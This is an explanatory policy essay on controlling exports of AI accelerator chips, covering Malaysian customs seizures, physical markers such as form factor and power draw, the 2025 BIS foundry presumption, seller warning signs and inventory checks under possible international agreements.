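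### Opening a box of "computer components"

Physical features are most useful to a customs officer who has a box, a false description and no access to the seller's records. Malaysia's customs department found two such shipments at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026:

| | June 5 | October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with advanced AI chips | 72 | 30 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electric components |
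| Total value | About $13 million | $12.2 million |
| Average value per server | About $180,000 | About $407,000 |

The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the June shipment was bound for another Asian country and would have needed a Malaysian permit. Authorities had detained one suspect by late June, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). In October, customs officials linked the second shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June, and called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)).

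An officer can see that a complete server is not an electric component without knowing the chip's TPP. Checking the description this way works even for a server full of ordinary-looking PCIe cards. A baseboard with eight large modules also gives the officer good reason to hold the server while someone looks up the part number. A high declared value can prompt the same lookup, since even the cheaper shipment averaged about 14 times the price of a typical server without accelerators, but a smuggler can declare a false value too.

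The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its license requirement to Malaysia in November 2026 because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Smugglers could respond by describing the goods correctly and lying only about the end user, so an officer who opened a box would find what the paperwork listed.

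## Using the markers in export rules and international agreements

A customs officer who holds a server because it has eight large modules is using form factor informally, as a reason to look up a part number. A regulator could also write form factor, power draw or cooling into a rule. The marker could then have one of four legal roles, and an error would have different consequences in each:

| Role | Example of a rule | If the marker flags a weak chip | If it misses a powerful chip |
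|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Every accelerator on a special module is covered | The chip needs a license anyway | The chip needs no license |
| Presumption | An accelerator on a special module is covered unless its maker shows otherwise | The maker has to supply proof | The assembler has no duty to ask |
| Trigger for a check | Staff must look up any accelerator on a special module | Staff lose a few minutes | Staff may not look |
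| Cross-check of totals | Declared accelerators must match cold plates or electricity | The regulator asks a needless question | A false declaration may pass |

### Definitions and how designers respond to them

A marker works badly as a definition even if nobody tries to evade it. In the 18-product test, the module rule missed half the covered products. Evasion would add to the errors, because chip designers adapt their products to the rules.

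Nvidia's chips for China show how quickly a company can redesign products to fall outside export limits. The US rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had high arithmetic performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. About a month later, Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, followed in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones, and it extended the limits to them in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20 and the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card with 11 percent fewer compute units than the RTX 4090.

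Nvidia's A800 is the closest precedent for a definition based on markers. Connection speed usually went together with computing power, as form factor and wattage do, but Nvidia could reduce the chip's connection speed without reducing its computing power.

Products already on sale give a rough idea of how much performance a designer would sacrifice to escape each kind of test:

| Test to escape | Change | TPP before | TPP after | Loss |
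|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special module | Gaudi 3 module to Gaudi 3 card | 26,800 | 26,800 | None |
| Special module | H200 module to H200 NVL card | 15,800 | 13,400 | 15% |
| Rated power above 500 W | H100 module to 350 W card | 15,800 | 12,100 | 23% |
| Liquid cooling | B300 in an air-cooled server | 54,000 | 54,000 | None |
| TPP of 4,800 | RTX 4090 to RTX 4090 D | 5,300 | 4,700 | 11% |
| TPP of 4,800 | H100 to H20 | 15,800 | 2,370 | 85% |

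TPP understates some of these losses because it doesn't measure a card's slower links or the greater height of an air-cooled server. Other changes would cause almost no loss. For example, if a rule covered accelerators rated at 1,000 watts or more, Nvidia could rate the B200 at 999 watts.

Avoiding a form-factor or cooling test may take about as much engineering work as avoiding a TPP limit. A card needs a new board and cooler, and Nvidia could make the H20 by switching off parts of an existing die. The tests differ more in what the customer receives. A chip redesigned to escape a TPP limit has to fall below that limit, even when the change is small, as with the RTX 4090 D, while a chip moved to a card or an air-cooled server can keep all of its computing power.

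### The foundry rule of January 2025

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a legal presumption for foundries and packaging companies, meaning a conclusion that stands until someone disproves it. Whether the presumption applies depends on the chip's physical features.

Until then, a foundry relied heavily on what its customer said about a chip's performance. Under Red Flag 19, a warning sign in the regulations, producers were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order dies just below 50 billion and have another company combine them in one package. Some contracts also prevent foundries from analyzing the design file, and performance is hard to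 judge from the file anyway. The bureau therefore chose features that companies can verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

Under the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected in February 2025, a foundry or packaging company works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the part is a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. If so, it must presume that the chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers.
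2. It checks who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", a data sheet or other statement from that designer, showing that TPP and performance density are below the limits of 3A090.a, overcomes the presumption.
3. For other designers, it looks at the finished package. The presumption falls if the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and if the company vouching for this is either an approved packaging company or the foundry itself, packaging the die outside Macau and the Group D:5 countries.
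4. If neither route works, it must treat the chip as covered.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit in step 3 rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The corrected text gives no higher limit for 2028.

The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the process's maximum transistor density. If that density is 130 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 200 square millimeters would have at most 26 billion transistors and would pass. The estimate for a die of 250 square millimeters would be 32.5 billion, but the true count may be well below that, because few designs fill every part of the die so densely. In such borderline cases, the company can count the transistors in the design file with standard software.

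The H20 shows why the presumption has to be rebuttable. It uses the same 80-billion-transistor die as the H100, with many compute units switched off, so its transistor count makes it look like a covered chip. Because Nvidia is an approved designer, its own statement of the H20's performance is enough to rebut the presumption.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. "Authorized" is a temporary status for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, if they have no parent company in Macau or a Group D:5 country. These designers must give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry passes this on in quarterly reports, along with the models and quantities sold.

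The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff for this temporary status from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied to become approved, and only for 180 days after it applies. The bureau's summary of the November rule mentions no further extension.

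The November rule also restricted the transistor-count route in step 3. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the route is closed to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the countries of Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five newly added ones. The change aims to stop Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts with fewer transistors and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. A small designer in Singapore can therefore no longer clear a modest 14-nanometer chip by having an approved packaging company vouch for its transistor count. The rule is in force, but Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

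### A presumption for server factories

This presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so companies that only assemble servers have no duties under it. It also doesn't apply to goods classified under the control list's entries for computers that contain covered chips.

Red Flag 19 covers more products, because it also mentions computers, electronic assemblies and components. A company that encounters such a product has to investigate, and if doubts remain, it should ask the bureau for an opinion or apply for a license. Red Flag 19 would cover the MI350P, which none of the three markers identifies. The card has high-bandwidth memory, and its package has half as many compute dies as the MI350X, which has 185 billion transistors according to AMD. The flag would not cover the RTX 5090, because that card has no high-bandwidth memory.

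An assembler could not use the foundry rule's features in the same way, because the manufacturing process and die area are usually not visible on a finished part. A regulator would have to substitute features an assembler can check, such as a board with no PCIe edge connector, a 48- or 54-volt supply and fast links to identical boards.

A written statement from the designer would also be weaker evidence at a server factory than at a foundry. A foundry made the die, so it knows which chip the statement describes. A server factory could receive a genuine H20 data sheet with a crate of H100 modules. The rule would therefore also have to require proof of identity, either serial numbers that the chip maker confirms or cryptographic attestation.

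Suppose a country presumes that any accelerator on a board without a PCIe edge connector is covered, unless an approved designer states its performance and confirms the serial numbers. A server factory there receives three deliveries:

- **400 modules labeled H20.** Nvidia confirms the serial numbers and a TPP of about 2,370, so the factory can clear the whole delivery with one request.
- **50 boards from a start-up that is not an approved designer.** The start-up claims a TPP of 3,000, but its statement doesn't count. The factory runs the 16-bit matrix multiplication described earlier, which takes 20 milliseconds. That is 440 trillion operations per second, so the TPP is at least 7,000 and the boards are covered.
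- **200 MI350P cards.** They have PCIe edge connectors, so no presumption applies, although each has a TPP of at least 18,400.

If the start-up's boards had taken 60 milliseconds, the result would have been inconclusive. The factory would then have to treat them as covered or send a sample to an independent laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires such laboratory testing for H200-class exports to China. For the third delivery, the regulator could add high-bandwidth memory as a second trigger, which would cover the MI350P, the H200 NVL and the Gaudi 3 card, but not the L40S or the gaming cards.

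The burden on an honest factory would be modest, because the designer has to state a model's performance only once. Checking serial numbers takes more work, but chip makers could automate it. Small designers would probably bear most of the burden, since they would have to seek approval or pay for tests before a factory would accept their products.

### Warning signs for server sellers

A marker can be less accurate if it only triggers a closer check and that check is quick. Most official warning signs for sales of advanced chips concern the customer rather than the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11. Several involve addresses, such as a home address on an order too large for personal use, or an office shared with a sanctioned company. Others involve the customer's history, such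 as having received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.

One of the 11 uses power and cooling, though as a test of the buyer. A seller should be suspicious if a data center cannot confirm that it has enough electricity, cooling and space to run the servers. Before a sale, the bureau asks the seller to:

- check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order
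- explain the license requirements and obtain a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use
- get written confirmation that the data center can run this type of server, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent auditor
- look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

These steps are guidance, and the bureau says they need not replace checks that already work. Ignoring them is still risky, because a seller must not proceed if it knows a violation is about to occur, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

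Wattage is more useful here than for identifying chips. In the Taiwanese case of the 130 B300 servers, an honest comparison of the servers' power draw with the site's power capacity would have stopped the sale.

The 10-megawatt guideline is now much too high to identify every data center that matters under the November rule. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 86 Rubin accelerators, which would need roughly 270 kilowatts in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, less than 3 percent of 10 megawatts. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across linked sites, so an operator could exceed it without any large building.

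### Checking declared totals

An agreement that limits or counts accelerators would need a total from each factory. The basic check is the same as for any valuable stock:

opening stock + received = shipped + scrapped + closing stock

Suppose a factory starts the week with 1,600 Rubin accelerators and receives 144,000, for a total of 145,600. It ships 142,000, scraps 200 and has 2,800 left, which accounts for 145,000. The missing 600 are only 0.4 percent of the total, but their combined TPP is 84 million, seven times the November rule's threshold for a data center.

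Checks based on cooling parts or electricity use could expose a factory that declares only half its output, but they are far too imprecise to find 600 missing accelerators. For that, an inspector needs serial numbers from the factory's suppliers and customers.

Counting modules without identifying them would also give a poor estimate of computing power. Eight H20s have about the same TPP as 1.2 H100s, while eight Rubins have the TPP of about 71. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that seeks to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would require monitoring of clusters with computing power above 16 H100-equivalents. Measured by TPP, a server with eight B200s would exceed that threshold, but one with eight MI350Ps would not. An assembler applying the draft would need the model name and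 the number of chips, and form factor could at most help it find the servers to count.

It may be better to start the count at the foundries. In its foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security made them responsible for the quarterly reports partly because only a few foundries can make such advanced chips, while there are many more designers and packaging companies. Assemblers could then report where the chips went, which foundries usually don't know.

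### Published specifications and observable features

Companies have good reasons to prefer a definition based on published specifications. A server maker can look up TPP before ordering, competitors using the same data sheet should reach the same answer, and nobody has to judge whether an unusual board counts as a module.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents most of the US chip industry, also wanted certainty. In its comments, it called Red Flag 19 helpful but said a list of named entities would be more useful, because companies could load it into their transaction-screening software. It also asked that companies be able to determine where a customer is headquartered from public, easily available information. The same reasoning supports classifying chips by their data sheets.

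The association also asked to exclude chips sold to the general public from stock, if buyers can install them without much help. Controls on such products are hard to enforce because of how stores sell them. The exclusion would probably remove cards like the RTX 5090 from the export rule, so the module rule's errors in the 18-product test would fall from nine to seven. It would also make a chip's legal status depend partly on whether it is sold at retail, and workshops in China already turn retail gaming cards into server cards.

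Published specifications describe a model, but the object an inspector is examining may not be that model. A new custom chip may have no public data sheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security solved a similar problem with foundries without changing the definition of a covered chip. Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density still determine which chips the rule covers, while physical features determine when a company can no longer rely on a customer's word that a chip isn't covered. Rules for assemblers could make the same division.

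A physical measurement can also work in a definition that includes performance. US export rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A designer can't avoid that definition just by changing the cabinet's appearance. The association suggested that the bureau ask its technical advisers whether a similar definition could work for "datacenter", a term the license exceptions depend on.

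Chips that report or limit their own use would reduce the need for outside markers, but the association warned that foreign customers might avoid them for fear of US surveillance. It also doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors shipped each year. That figure includes every kind of chip, while Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply annual sales of roughly 10 million AI accelerators, about 0.001 percent of the total.

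### Assemblers outside an agreement

US export controls still apply to a covered chip after it is installed in a server, so they can reach an assembler in a country with no such rules. They also cover many foreign-made chips, because the factories that make them use US technology. Morrison Foerster explains that the November data-center control does not allow the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

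An international agreement would bind only its members, so it would need another way to reach assemblers in other countries. Members that make the chips could refuse to supply assemblers that don't agree by contract to the same reporting and inspections. They could also ship finished trays instead of separate modules, which would leave fewer steps to monitor abroad. Either method would be easier to enforce while a few companies control the supply of boards and packages.

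Resale would remain a problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes an exporter that ships chips to an ODM, which builds servers and sells them to distributors, who resell them to their own customers. The exporter may not know the final use. If the ODM is outside the agreement, its contract would have to require reports from the distributors too, and the chip supplier would need to be willing to stop deliveries when reports don't arrive.

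These contracts would not apply to chips made entirely outside the agreement. If China stayed out, for example, Huawei could design accelerators, have them made in China and put them in its own servers without any member handling a part. Inspectors would have no serial numbers to compare and no right to enter the factory. They could look for large electricity supplies and cooling equipment at data centers, but these would give only a rough estimate of the number of chips.

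Strict conditions could also encourage customers to buy from such suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association says some foreign companies already avoid US parts, even when the rules don't directly affect them, because they fear delays or future restrictions. Outside assemblers would have less reason to switch if they only had to report serial numbers and destinations than if they needed a license for every board with a 54-volt supply.
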